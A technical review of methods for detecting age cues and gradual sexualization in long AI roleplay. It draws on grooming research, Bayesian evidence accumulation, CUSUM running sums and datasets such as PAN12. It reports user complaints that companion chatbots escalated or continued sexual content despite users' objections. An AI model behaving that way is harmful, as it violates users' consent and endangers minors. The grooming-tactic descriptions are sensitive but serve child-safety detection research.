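# Detecting Age Cues and Sexualized Drift in Long AI Roleplay Conversations

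## What has to be detected in a roleplay conversation

In AI roleplay, a user and a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write a story together in character. The user writes a character's speech or actions, the model replies as another character, and the story continues for as long as the user likes. Many of these stories are romantic or sexual, and some of the people writing them are under 18, so the companies that run the services filter the text automatically. The simplest filters score each message separately, which works when one message contains the whole problem. In a long roleplay, signs that someone is under 18 may emerge gradually and the story may gradually turn sexual, so that no single message is alarming.

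On Character.AI, one of the largest roleplay services, users make the characters themselves. A creator must supply a name and an opening greeting and may add a description and further instructions, all of which go to the language model, as Kieserman, Mai and colleagues explain in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). They collected 5.76 million of these profiles and analysed 2,468. Of the most popular ones, 63% set up an intimate relationship between the character and the user. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar open-source software, in which users combine a model with a "character card", a short text giving the character's identity and manner. Many services also store memories of the user to keep the character consistent from day to day.

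These conversations vary widely in length. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 64 turns (single messages by either party) and a median of 32 in 98 donated Character.AI conversations. For 47 conversations on Replika, a companion app, the mean was 564 and the median only 30, because a few were extremely long. The study excluded story roleplay unconnected with the user's own identity, so its figures describe a related but different kind of chat. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) included roleplay. Its 237 American adults donated 4,664 Character.AI sessions, averaging about 100 messages each, and 68% of the sessions contained romantic or intimate roleplay. Conversations of several hundred turns are therefore a minority, but they give slow change the most time to develop.

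### Age cues and sexualized drift

An age cue is anything in the dialogue that bears on whether a person or a character is under 18. The plainest cue is a stated age, but more often it is a detail of daily life. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, lists school schedules, examinations and parental restrictions as cues that point to a minor, and work and housing as cues that point to an adult. Their system gives priority to strong cues, such as a school assignment the user is working on or a settled adult responsibility. Emotional tone, family conflict and writing style are weak cues, which count only when several of them fit one account of the person's circumstances and no stronger cue contradicts it.

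Age cues contradict each other often enough that a system needs a rule for handling them. A user may mention a school timetable early on and a rent payment fifty turns later, which could describe either a trainee teacher or a 17-year-old living away from home. When the evidence is insufficient, Zhang's team has the system return the label for "adult", with a warning that the label means only that the dialogue does not support minor status and does not verify adulthood.

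Sexualized drift happens when a conversation moves towards sexual content in small steps. A friendship between two characters becomes a romance, the romance becomes physical, and later the scene becomes sexual. Ordinary romantic fiction takes the same course. Some of the Reddit users whose posts Kieserman's team read were annoyed that characters fell in love too soon.

On a service for adults, an operator may permit age cues or sexual content alone, but the combination is harmful. Mentioning homework breaks no rule, and sexual roleplay between adults is a commercial product. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had given its chatbot Grok a highly sexualized companion character, and that OpenAI was planning adult content for users who opt in. A filter that detects only sexual content must either block it for everyone, including adults, or allow it for everyone, including children. A filter that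 detects only age cues would also flag adults who mention school, such as teachers.

### User age and character age

Two ages matter, and each has its own rule. User age is the age of the person typing, and a user who is a minor should get no sexual roleplay, whatever the ages of the characters. Character age is the age of a figure in the story, and a character who is a minor may not be sexualized for any user, including an adult who has proved their age.

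OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, shows the difference in practice. Some of its rules apply to everyone and no user or developer can override them, while others may vary with characteristics of the user such as age. One fixed rule concerns the characters in the story: models must never help create child sexual abuse material, in any deployment. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised an earlier version in which the category of "prohibited content" consisted solely of sexual content involving minors. That ban also covered transforming text the user had supplied, so it applied no matter who wrote the passage first.

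The rule about users came with a separate set of principles for 13- to 17-year-olds. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI told its models to take extra care with romantic or sexualized roleplay. The news site CW Pakistan reported a stricter rule, that the model may not play a romantic partner for a user under 18 or describe physical intimacy, even in fiction. OpenAI applies these protections by account, estimating the user's age and using the under-18 settings when it is unsure. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, reported that a version called ChatGPT for Teens arrived on 19 August 2026 and that the system automatically switches users to it if it detects that they are under 18. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s altogether.

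An age attached to an account helps with the first rule if the estimate is right, but not with the second, because a character has no account. Kieserman's team found a stated age in only 23% of popular character profiles and 16% of randomly chosen ones. Among the profiles that stated an age, 21% of the popular and 28% of the random ones included at least one character aged 13 to 17, and 4% of each group included a character under 13. A fifth of popular profiles set the story in a school or other educational setting, which suggests a character's age but doesn't establish it. Some profiles contain a whole family or classroom, so one chatbot speaks for characters of several ages.

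The detector must assign each cue to the right party, which is called speaker binding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual mistakes are attributing to the speaker facts about a parent, a child, a quoted source or the speaker's own past self. An adult who recalls a hated mathematics teacher uses much the same vocabulary as a pupil who has one. A mother who mentions her son's homework is talking about a minor, and the only clue to her own age is that she is probably an adult.

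In roleplay, unlike ordinary chat, users write in the first person as someone else. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional dependence on companion chatbots, excluded 41 of 155 transcripts because in story roleplay a user's words need not describe the user. That was sensible for a study of real feelings, but a safety filter cannot discard those conversations, since they are the ones it exists for. If a user writes "I was kept behind after class" and means their own life, the rule on user age applies. If the line belongs to a pupil played by a 40-year-old, the rule on character age applies as soon as that pupil enters a sexual scene. When the speaker takes part in such a scene, both rules forbid sexual content, so the detector can act without deciding which one applies. Working out whom a cue describes matters most when it gives neither the user's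 age nor the current age of a character in the scene, as when an adult recalls childhood or a mother mentions her son, because a mistake there shuts down a permitted conversation.

The age cue can also come after the sexual content. A story may include a romance and a sexual scene with a character of unstated age, and only later mention that the character is in the tenth grade. The later message is harmless on its own and the earlier ones contain no age, so a detector catches the violation only if it reassesses the earlier scene after the age cue appears.

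### A running example

The following conversation takes place on a service for adults, and every character in the story is an adult. The user is 15 but never says so.

| Turn | What happens | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The user mentions a school timetable | The user is a teacher |
| 40 | The user mentions a parent's rule about evenings | The user is an adult living at home |
| 75 | The user mentions an examination next week | The user is at university |
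| 90 | The story turns romantic | Romance is common in adult roleplay |
| 180 | The story turns sexual | The service permits this between adults |

Each explanation in the right-hand column is plausible on its own, but for all of them to be true, the user would have to be a teacher who lives under a parent's evening rule and is about to sit an exam. That is possible but rather unlikely. The best moment to act is around turn 90, when romance first appears alongside the three cues, because by turn 180 the harm has already happened.

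### Three designs of detector

A per-message filter scores each message without the ones before it. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, running 17,305 pairs of user message and chatbot reply through OpenAI's moderation tool and then checking the flagged pairs by hand. The method takes little compute and suits content that is unacceptable in any setting. It fails on all five messages in the running example, because the first four contain nothing to flag and the fifth contains sexual content of a kind the service allows.

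A context-aware filter still judges the latest message, but it also reads earlier turns. CompanionGuard, which Liao's team built for companion chatbots, reads the preceding dialogue and the character's newest reply, then labels the reply safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe replies to one of 13 kinds of harm. Such a filter can miss cues that lie further back than it reads. Chu's team gave a language model up to four earlier turns as context when labelling turns for signs of distress, and results were stable with windows of 8, 12 or 16 turns. That seems reasonable for distress, since the cause is usually close by. In the running example, however, the last age cue comes 105 turns before the sexual content, outside all of these windows. The chatbot itself can also lose early cues. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT conversations may grow longer than the model can process, and that the system then cuts the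 history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. A timetable mentioned at turn 12 could easily be cut.

A conversation-level classifier either judges the whole conversation so far or carries a running risk score from turn to turn. The system that Zhang and colleagues built is of the first kind. It reads a complete dialogue and returns a verdict on the speaker's age, a confidence score and short quotations as evidence. It does not look for sexual content, so an operator would have to combine its verdict with the output of a second detector. A running score needs less computing, because the system updates a number at each turn instead of rereading the text. In the running example, the score would rise a little at turns 12, 40 and 75 and could cross the threshold at turn 90. Errors persist in both kinds of classifier. If the classifier wrongly takes a mother's remark at turn 12 to be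 about her own situation, the mistake affects how it judges everything she writes afterwards, unless some later cue corrects it.

Any of the three designs can use a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to label messages from users or another AI as safe or unsafe. The choice of model is separate from the choice of how much of the conversation it reads, so even a powerful guard model is still a per-message filter if it receives one message at a time.

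### How to count a detector's errors

Suppose a detector scans 1,000 conversations, 20 of which are harmful. It flags 65 conversations, of which 16 are harmful and 49 are harmless. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that are flagged, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that are flagged, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

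If only 2% of scanned conversations are harmful (the base rate), a detector that flags just one harmless conversation in twenty can still be wrong in three alarms out of four. There are so many more harmless conversations than harmful ones that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the true alarms.

Results also depend on which harmless cases a test includes. A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one, such as sexual talk between consenting adults or an adult student worrying about an exam. A detector tested only on separating roleplay from recipes may score well but wrongly flag both of these. Tests on long conversations can also measure warning latency, the number of messages exchanged before the detector raises an alarm. In the running example, a detector that reacts at turn 90 and one that reacts at turn 180 get the same credit for recall, although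 only the first reacts early enough to prevent any harm.

### How this differs from grooming between people

Grooming means building a relationship with a child in order to sexually abuse them. Researchers have studied how to detect it for much longer than they have studied AI roleplay, and models of how grooming unfolds are the natural starting point for theory. Grooming models describe a person with an aim, but in AI roleplay the pressure towards sexual content may come from the user, who may be an adult or a child, or from the language model, which can produce such content without having an aim.

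In several studies, users report that the chatbot introduced or escalated the sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), an analysis of Replika users' reports, found 177 complaints, 22.1% of the total, about sexual behaviour that the chatbot continued despite the user's objections. *Technically Love* (2026), which covers Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, records many accounts of unsolicited advances or abrupt escalation. One of the 16 people Deng and colleagues interviewed described characters becoming sexual when the user was not looking for it. People who complain are a poor sample for estimating how often this happens, and Kieserman and colleagues found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. But the reports do establish that a chatbot can make a story sexual without being asked. Some describe a sudden jump rather than a drift, and a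 per-message filter has a fair chance of catching that.

A detector that scores only the user's turns would miss drift that starts with the model, so it has to score the model's turns too. The operator can do this because it holds both sides of the conversation. It also generates the character's replies, so it can check each one and replace it before the user receives it, whereas a messaging service that suspects grooming can warn, block or report but cannot rewrite a person's message. Suspicion that is not strong enough to justify closing an account may still justify a milder step. Zhang's team suggests that a deployed system could ask for clarification or apply a more cautious policy when the evidence of age is weak. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help.

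An adult may also write a sexual story about a fictional child when no real child is in the conversation. The rule on character age still forbids this, but grooming has no equivalent case, so the training data for a detector built on chats between adults and children contains no examples of it.

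## Theory: how grooming unfolds and why weak signals must be added up

There are two reasons to judge a conversation as a whole. Research suggests that much of grooming happens in messages that look harmless, and probability theory explains how a detector can combine many weak signs into strong evidence. But the research describes human offenders, and the method of combining signs depends on assumptions that real conversations often break.

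### Models of grooming

Rachel O'Connell published one of the most cited models of grooming in 2003, after spending about 50 hours in online chat rooms posing as a child of 8, 10 or 12. Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam (2016), in *Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments*, summarise it as six phases. The adult makes friends with the child, builds a closer relationship, assesses the risk that a parent will notice, makes the relationship exclusive and secret, introduces sexual topics, and finally tries to reduce the child's fear and the chance of being caught.

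Olson and colleagues built another influential model in 2007 from published research on abuse outside the internet. They call the process luring and describe it as a cycle. The offender gains access to the child and then cultivates the child's trust, which is the core of the model. Once he has that trust, he accustoms the child to sexual contact and presents it as beneficial. He also isolates the child from other people and finally arranges to meet.

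Lorenzo-Dus's team compared these ideas with 24 chat logs, about 75,000 words in total, from Perverted-Justice, an American volunteer group whose adult members posed as children online and published the logs after a conviction. The team analysed the offenders' side and could label a passage with several strategies, which could reveal overlap that a single label would hide. They found a phase between the first contact and the attempt to meet, which they call entrapment. It has four processes that ran side by side: building trust, sexual gratification, isolation, and compliance testing (checking how far the child will go along). Compliance testing occurred throughout the logs, although research on offline grooming had placed it after trust was fully developed.

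Later authors disagree about whether O'Connell meant the stages to come in a fixed order. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues call the model linear, but Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012), in *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*, report that O'Connell allowed the order, frequency and extent of the stages to vary. Gupta's team had a psychologist label 75 Perverted-Justice chats, 47,416 lines in all, with O'Connell's stages, and the chats showed little order. A fifth of the moves between stages (404) led from arranging a meeting, supposedly the last stage, to another stage.

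Conversations with real children have the same loose structure. In *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021) analysed 38 chats between convicted men and children aged 13 to 15, supplied by two Australian police organisations. They identified 72 tactics and found no set sequence. A scoping review, *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, still describes stages running from first contact to exploitation, and adds that digital communication may speed them up. A detector that checks for stages in the right order would miss many of the conversations in these studies. Adding up evidence in whatever order it arrives avoids this problem.

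### Why most messages contain no alarming word

Building trust was the most frequent process in the 24 logs. Offenders do this by exchanging personal details, talking about relationships and hobbies, giving praise and making small talk. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that most of the strategies in this model contain nothing a keyword list would catch. Even the praise is often not sexual. A researcher who studied chats with decoys (adults posing as children) told The Independent that sexual compliments made up between a quarter and more than half of all compliments, depending on how fast the offender moved.

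Gupta and colleagues found that relationship forming took up more than a third of the lines in a conversation, more than any other stage. Sexual talk accounted for about 24% and arranging a meeting for 17%. Relationship forming was also the hardest stage to recognise from vocabulary. Fewer categories of words predicted it than any other stage, because the talk in it is so general. School and homework are typical subjects, so a message about homework could be an age cue, part of an offender's effort to build trust, or both, though in most conversations it is neither.

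Comparing how the two speakers talk is of limited help in recognising grooming. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus (2025), in *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children’s and groomers’ talk in online grooming*, studied 75 chats between offenders and real children that British police had shared. They grouped the word pairs typical of each side by function and found that all but one of the categories appeared on both sides, often in similar proportions. They also found subtler differences, such as that offenders tended to use emphasis when talking about sex, and children when talking about feelings. But they conclude that recognising grooming takes contextual knowledge such as the speakers' ages.

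Sabadin's team give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to mention something to a parent. The message isolates the child if an unknown adult sends it, but the same words are harmless if an older sibling sends them about a surprise present. A per-message filter must give both the same score, since only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish them.

In *Toward Integrated Solutions*, a review of grooming research in the social sciences and computing, An, Silva and colleagues (2025) write that early grooming is hard to tell from harmless talk without context and timing. Yet computing research has mostly treated detection as classifying a fixed piece of text. Few social scientists study how grooming develops over time either, and only five of the social-science articles in the review dealt with behavioural stages.

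### Offenders who skip the slow build-up

Some offenders work quickly. Powell and colleagues sorted the 38 men in their study into three groups by their tactics. The largest group, with 20 men, averaged fewer than three sessions with the child and introduced sexual references and requests for images early, sometimes at first contact. A middle group of 13 averaged about seven sessions. Only five men carried on the long, carefully managed relationship that "grooming" usually suggests, averaging about 13 sessions.

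In *Online predators still loom charge new research warns*, researchers on a European project told CORDIS that police logs included conversations that became sexual within two minutes. Offenders said in interviews that they didn't need grooming when they could ask immediately and move on to another child if they got no answer. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues also found a good deal of explicit language in their logs. The offenders who used it most did less to build trust. The seven most explicit had a mean age of 27, compared with 41 for the seven least explicit.

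Part of the disagreement is about how to define grooming. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* distinguishes solicitation, which can happen once with very little interaction, from grooming, which is a process. By that definition, many of Powell's fast offenders were not grooming, but a child-safety system still has to detect them.

These samples are not a reliable guide to the proportion of fast and slow offenders. The decoy archive probably contains too many slow ones. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, argue that the volunteers, being adults, could not send pictures or appear on camera, so offenders who wanted quick results went elsewhere. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus left out chats of fewer than 200 words, which would remove some of the fastest offenders. Powell's cases all ended in convictions, and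 explicit messages are easier to prosecute than friendly ones, so that sample may contain too many fast offenders. The samples are still enough to establish that both kinds exist. A per-message filter has a good chance of catching an offender who is explicit in the first few messages, and reading the whole conversation matters most for catching the others.

### How weak cues combine

Suppose that 5% of the users of a roleplay service are minors. The odds that a given user is a minor are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that minors are twice as likely as adults to mention a school timetable. Statisticians call this factor of two a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives a simple way to use it:

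new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one mention, the odds are 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. That is almost double the starting probability but still far too low to act on. If the user then produces five more cues, each independent of the others and twice as likely from a minor as from an adult, the odds double each time. The six doublings multiply the starting odds by 64, which makes them 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

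A per-message filter starts again from 5% at every message, so it would estimate 9.5% at each of the six cues and never reach 77%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a system can keep one number for each user and add a little to it at each cue.

Fewer cues are needed to reach the same probability when each cue is stronger. Three cues that are each four times as likely from a minor have the same effect as six that are each twice as likely. Cues that point to an adult lower the odds in the same way. If a user with a 77% probability of being a minor then describes a rent payment, and adults are four times as likely as minors to do that, the probability falls to 46%. On a service with a smaller share of minors, the starting probability would be lower, so the same cues would lead to a lower final probability.

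### When cues overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent among minors and among adults. School cues are not independent in either group. A teacher who mentions a timetable, for example, is also likely to mention homework, marking and exams, because they are all part of the job. If six overlapping cues carry only as much information as three independent ones, a system that multiplies all six ratios will report a probability of 77% when the correct figure is 30%.

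Overlap can also limit how much a whole category of evidence can prove. Suppose one adult in ten works in a school or has children at one, and these adults mention school as often as pupils do. School cues can rule out the other nine adults in ten, but they can't distinguish a pupil from one of these adults, so they raise the odds that a user is a pupil by at most a factor of ten. If the starting probability is 5%, it can never rise above about 34%, even after a hundred mentions of school.

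To get past that ceiling, a detector needs a different kind of cue. In the running example, the parent's rule about evenings adds more evidence than a second remark about school would, because teachers also talk about school but few of them have to be home by nine.

The grooming studies also show overlap. Among the 24 offenders in Lorenzo-Dus's study, those who did more to build trust also used more sexual talk, isolation and attempts to meet. The correlations were between 0.48 and 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chat length may explain some of this, since longer chats contain more of everything. Either way, a detector that counted each strategy as a separate piece of evidence would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

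Anyone who chats for long enough will eventually mention school, so a system that counts only the cues that appear will also rate every user as more likely to be a minor as the conversation gets longer. Suppose that in any ten messages a minor has a 20% chance of mentioning school and an adult has a 10% chance. A mention doubles the odds that the user is a minor, but ten messages without one should lower those odds slightly, by a factor of 0.8/0.9. In a conversation of 200 messages, a typical adult mentions school in two of the 20 ten-message stretches. If the estimated probability that the user is a minor starts at 5%, counting only those two mentions raises it to 17%, while also counting the 18 stretches without a mention lowers it to 2.5%. A typical minor mentions school in four stretches, which gives 46% if only the mentions are counted and 11% if all 20 stretches are. Under these assumptions,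 the frequency of school talk is weak evidence even over 200 messages.

### A running sum for gradual change

A user's age stays practically the same during a conversation, so evidence about it can accumulate from the first message to the last. Sexualized drift is a change that begins at some point, and the detector has to notice it soon after it begins. The standard tool for this in factory quality control is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers use to notice that a machine has started to go slightly wrong. Its formula is

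S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score, between 0 and 1, that a classifier gives to message t, and the allowance k is the score that counts as normal. At each message the system adds x(t) − k to the running sum S, and resets S to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level.

The following seven messages have steadily rising scores. A per-message filter with a threshold of 0.8 flags none of them. The running sum uses k = 0.3 and an alarm level of 0.5.

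| Message | Score x(t) | x(t) − k | Running sum S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.60 (alarm) |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With these settings, the running sum also catches everything the filter catches. A single message that scores 0.8 adds 0.5 to the sum, which is enough for an alarm even if the sum was at zero. An offender who is explicit at once therefore triggers both detectors with the same message. The sum can only add alarms to those from the filter, and some of the added alarms will be false. Because the system checks the sum after every message, a long harmless chat also has many chances to reach the alarm threshold. This is one reason to send an alarm to a slower second check before acting on it.

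Because the sum never falls below zero, a long innocent opening can't hide what follows. Suppose 100 messages score 0.1 each and the messages after them score 0.5 each. Without this rule, the sum would be −20 when the scores rose, and the alarm would come after 103 higher-scoring messages instead of three.

Choosing k is harder. It should lie above the average score of harmless messages and below the average score of drifting ones, but these averages may be close together. In an ordinary romance between two adult characters, for example, every message might score 0.35. The filter would flag none of them, but with k = 0.3 the running sum grows by 0.05 per message and triggers an alarm at the tenth. Raising k to 0.4 prevents this false alarm, but then the seven messages in the table cause no alarm either. Lowering k to 0.2 brings the alarm in the table one message earlier, but the romance then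 triggers an alarm at its fourth message.

No value of k fixes this if x(t) measures only sexual or romantic content, because the harmless story and the harmful one may contain the same scenes and differ only in the age of the user or a character. An operator could let the alarm level depend on the probability that either is a minor. At 2%, a service for adults would let the story continue. At 30%, it might ask the user's age when romance begins, and at 77%, it would stop the romance at its first step.

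### Why age evidence must outlast the window

That arrangement works only if the system still has the age evidence when the drift begins. A context-aware filter that reads only the latest 50 messages loses it. When the story in the running example becomes romantic at turn 90, the window covers turns 41 to 90 and contains only the last of the three age cues, the examination. If each cue doubles the odds and the three are independent, the probability that the user is a minor is 30% based on the full conversation but 9.5% based on the window. When the story becomes sexual at turn 180, the window begins at turn 131 and contains no age cues, so the filter's estimate is back at 5%.

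A longer window only delays this problem. A window of 200 messages would cover the whole example but not the same user's next conversation, which might begin with the romance. The running sum also loses earlier evidence, because a few messages without signals return it to zero. This reset is useful for tracking drift, since a story that has moved on from a romantic scene should not stay under suspicion. But it is a mistake for tracking age, because a user who was 15 at turn 12 is still 15 at turn 180.

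The system therefore needs to store an age estimate outside the window and update it when a new cue arrives. The estimate takes very little space to store but is difficult to correct. A mother who writes about her son's homework may look like a minor for 60 turns, until she mentions that he is her son. The system then needs to remove the son's cues and recalculate. It cannot do this from the probability alone, so it must also keep a list of cues, with the turn and the party to whom it assigned each one. Removing two of six independent cues lowers the probability from 77% to 46%.

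A stored belief about a user's age can also go out of date. Users turn 18, and a younger sibling may borrow an account. The user's age should carry over from one story to another, but beliefs about characters need separate records because a character's age applies only to that character's story. The system also needs a record of each sexual scene and who was in it, so that it can reassess the scene if a character's age emerges later.

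### Real scores and AI characters

The scores and likelihood ratios in these examples are invented. Adding up real ones makes a faint signal stronger, but only if they carry some information. A cue that minors and adults mention equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a hundred such cues leave the odds unchanged. Similarly, if a classifier gives each message in a slow drift the same score it would give any friendly message, the running sum stays at zero.

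Combining signals also compounds errors. Suppose a detector treats some habit of speech as 1.1 times as likely from a minor when it is just as common among adults. That error would hardly matter in one message, but after 31 occurrences, which is not many in a conversation of several hundred turns, the detector gives an ordinary adult a 50% chance of being a minor. Only tests on long conversations by people of known age can show whether the ratios are accurate enough to multiply.

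Sabadin and colleagues suggest that scoring a message by its function, such as requesting secrecy, might give a clearer signal than scoring its words, but they have not tested this hypothesis. They know of no public set of grooming examples that pairs harmful messages with harmless ones that use the same words.

It is unclear how far the grooming models apply to an AI character. Trust-building is informative in a chat between strangers because most adults have no reason to befriend an unknown child. A companion chatbot offers praise, small talk and questions about the user's day to everyone, so the same behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The relationship may not need to form during the chat, since most popular Character.AI profiles set up an intimate one before the first message. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus suggest that offenders and children sound especially alike when they adopt personas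 and play out a sexual scene, and in AI roleplay both parties have personas from the start.

Other parts of the grooming models have no obvious counterpart in AI roleplay. A human offender checks whether a parent is nearby because he fears being caught, and he proposes a meeting because he wants one. A language model has neither reason, though it may imitate both behaviours as part of a story. The gradual introduction of sexual content does have a counterpart, and the odds calculation and the running sum work the same way whether the user or the model introduces it. A detector that relied on risk assessment and requests to meet could miss a conversation that ends in a sexual scene with a 15-year-old, because those behaviours may never appear.

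## Tests on archived grooming chats

Computer scientists have worked on automatic grooming detection for more than a decade, and nearly all of them have used chats from one source, the volunteer group Perverted-Justice. Chats with real victims are very hard to obtain, partly because many countries, including Germany, forbid anyone outside a criminal investigation to obtain sexual chats with real children, as Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) note in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*. The Perverted-Justice decoys were adults, so researchers can study their chats legally. Tests on this archive are the longest-running evidence on whether a detector does better when it reads more of a conversation, but faults in the archive inflate several of the published scores.

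### The datasets

Perverted-Justice says its decoys' chats led to more than 600 convictions between 2003 and 2016. Cook, Zilka and colleagues recount in *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (2023) that critics called the work vigilantism, and that some argued persistent decoys came close to entrapment. Gupta and colleagues point out that Perverted-Justice published copies of the chats but not the original logs, so nobody can check that the copies are complete.

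PAN12 comes from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs. The organisers took grooming chats from Perverted-Justice, and harmless ones from public chat channels and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. They cut each conversation wherever nobody wrote for 25 minutes and dropped most pieces longer than 150 messages. This left about 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them from grooming chats. *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017) reports 142 offenders in the training part and 254 in the test part, so thousands of grooming segments come from fewer than 400 people. The harmless chats include sexual chat between consenting adults, which is useful because a detector could mistake it for grooming. The segments are in no order, so they can't be used to measure how early in a conversation a detector would react.

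ChatCoder2, from 2011, contains 497 complete Perverted-Justice chats and no harmless ones. Its makers labelled each message in 155 of the chats as exchanging personal information, grooming, approach (working towards a meeting) or none of these. They based the categories on the luring model of Olson and colleagues.

Vogt's team joined the two datasets in 2021 to make PANC. They kept all the complete grooming chats and added harmless PAN12 segments of 6 to 150 messages between exactly two people. They also made a copy of the grooming chats and cut it into segments like the harmless ones.

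| Dataset | Grooming chats | Harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
| PAN12 | Segments, 2.58% of about 222,000 | Segments from chat channels and Omegle |
| ChatCoder2 | 497 complete chats | None |
| PANC | The same 497 complete chats, averaging 2,075 messages, and 3,179 segments cut from them | 29,331 PAN12 segments, averaging 36 messages |

### Decoys in place of children

Linguists who compared decoy chats with chats involving real children found that the decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that some offenders use on children. Cook's team states that decoys neither made the first contact nor introduced sexual content, but Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators*, write that the volunteer decoys often tried to get the offender to be explicit and to arrange a meeting. Both accounts can be true if a decoy waited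 for the offender to raise the subject and then encouraged him to continue. Because the decoys were collecting evidence, their chats may contain clearer evidence than a real child's would.

In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) trained separate models on offenders' chats with real victims, with decoys and with police officers. Each model read three messages at a time and estimated how many of twelve grooming strategies were present, with a half point for partial use. On passages with few strategies, the typical error (root mean squared error) was between 1.1 and 1.4 strategies. On the most severe passages, it was 3.0 for real victims, 2.8 for decoys and 2.6 for police. Many of the passages that the models scored inaccurately contained no explicit sexual language. In a companion study, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence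 Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) found that the share of coded language differs between the three kinds of chat and that model performance varies with it.

These gaps between victims and decoys are fairly small. But an operator would need to know how well a detector trained on decoys would work for real children. The results do not measure this, because the team tested each model on the same kind of chat it was trained on.

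The harmless chats in the data have problems too. Chehbouni's team observes that they come mostly from strangers in chat rooms and include none between friends, relatives or partners. Vogt's team suspects that a detector trained on them would raise false alarms on intimate talk between people who know each other well. The language is also dated, with no emojis.

PAN12 also labels chats by their source rather than their content. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025) notes that some Omegle chats labelled harmless may contain grooming. Lykousas and Patsakis add that the organisers did not remove cues specific to each platform, which may have inflated scores in the competition. A model could separate "grooming" from "harmless" chats by recognising the website, for example from how its users greet each other.

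### One message against five

Cook's team ran the most direct comparison between a per-message filter and a context-aware filter. Two forensic psychologists spent more than 600 hours labelling 6,771 offender messages from 24 Perverted-Justice chats. They looked for eleven strategies, such as building rapport, testing boundaries and managing the risk of discovery. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, to recognise each strategy. One version was given only the message to be classified, while the other was also given the four messages before it, two from each party.

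| Strategy | Recall from one message | Recall from five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 52% | 81% |
| Negotiation, such as arranging to meet | 50% | 67% |
| Testing boundaries | 31% | 76% |
| Risk management | 37% | 48% |

Precision also rose for three of these four strategies, though the average gain was marginal. Sexual topics were the exception, with precision falling from 70% to 65%. This drop would make sense if sexual content is usually clear from the message itself and extra text mostly adds noise. The strategies that gained most depend on earlier messages. For example, an offender who keeps repeating a request is exerting control, but the one-message model treated each repetition as a separate event and often misclassified it.

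The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The team split its data by message, so neighbouring messages from one chat could fall on both sides of the split. With five-message windows, the model may have seen parts of its test passages during training. Also, because every message came from an offender, the experiment shows that context helps a model recognise what an offender is doing, but it did not test whether context helps separate offenders from everyone else.

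Even with all the training data, the model agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. On four of the strategies, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.91 between two sets of human labels and 0.58 between the model and a human. The human figure is probably too high, because one set came from a researcher who was checking existing labels instead of labeling from scratch. The team also had an expert approve or reject the model's best example of each strategy in a conversation. This raised precision to about 94%, but recall was only 52%, or 63% when the expert saw the top three examples. Cook's team concluded that the technology could help researchers label chats but was not ready to detect grooming on live services.

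### The two-tier detector

Vogt's team had already built a detector that uses messages from much further back. Whenever a new message arrives, BERT, an earlier language model from Google, classifies the latest 50 messages, as a single window, as grooming or not. A second stage raises an alarm when enough of the last ten windows have been classified as grooming. The team set this threshold at five for its main tests, so a single suspicious window could not trigger an alarm.

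This makes it a conversation-level classifier, but its alarm depends only on the last 59 messages, the span of its ten overlapping 50-message windows. When the story in the running example turns sexual at turn 180, the alarm would depend only on messages from turn 122 onward, which come after all three age cues.

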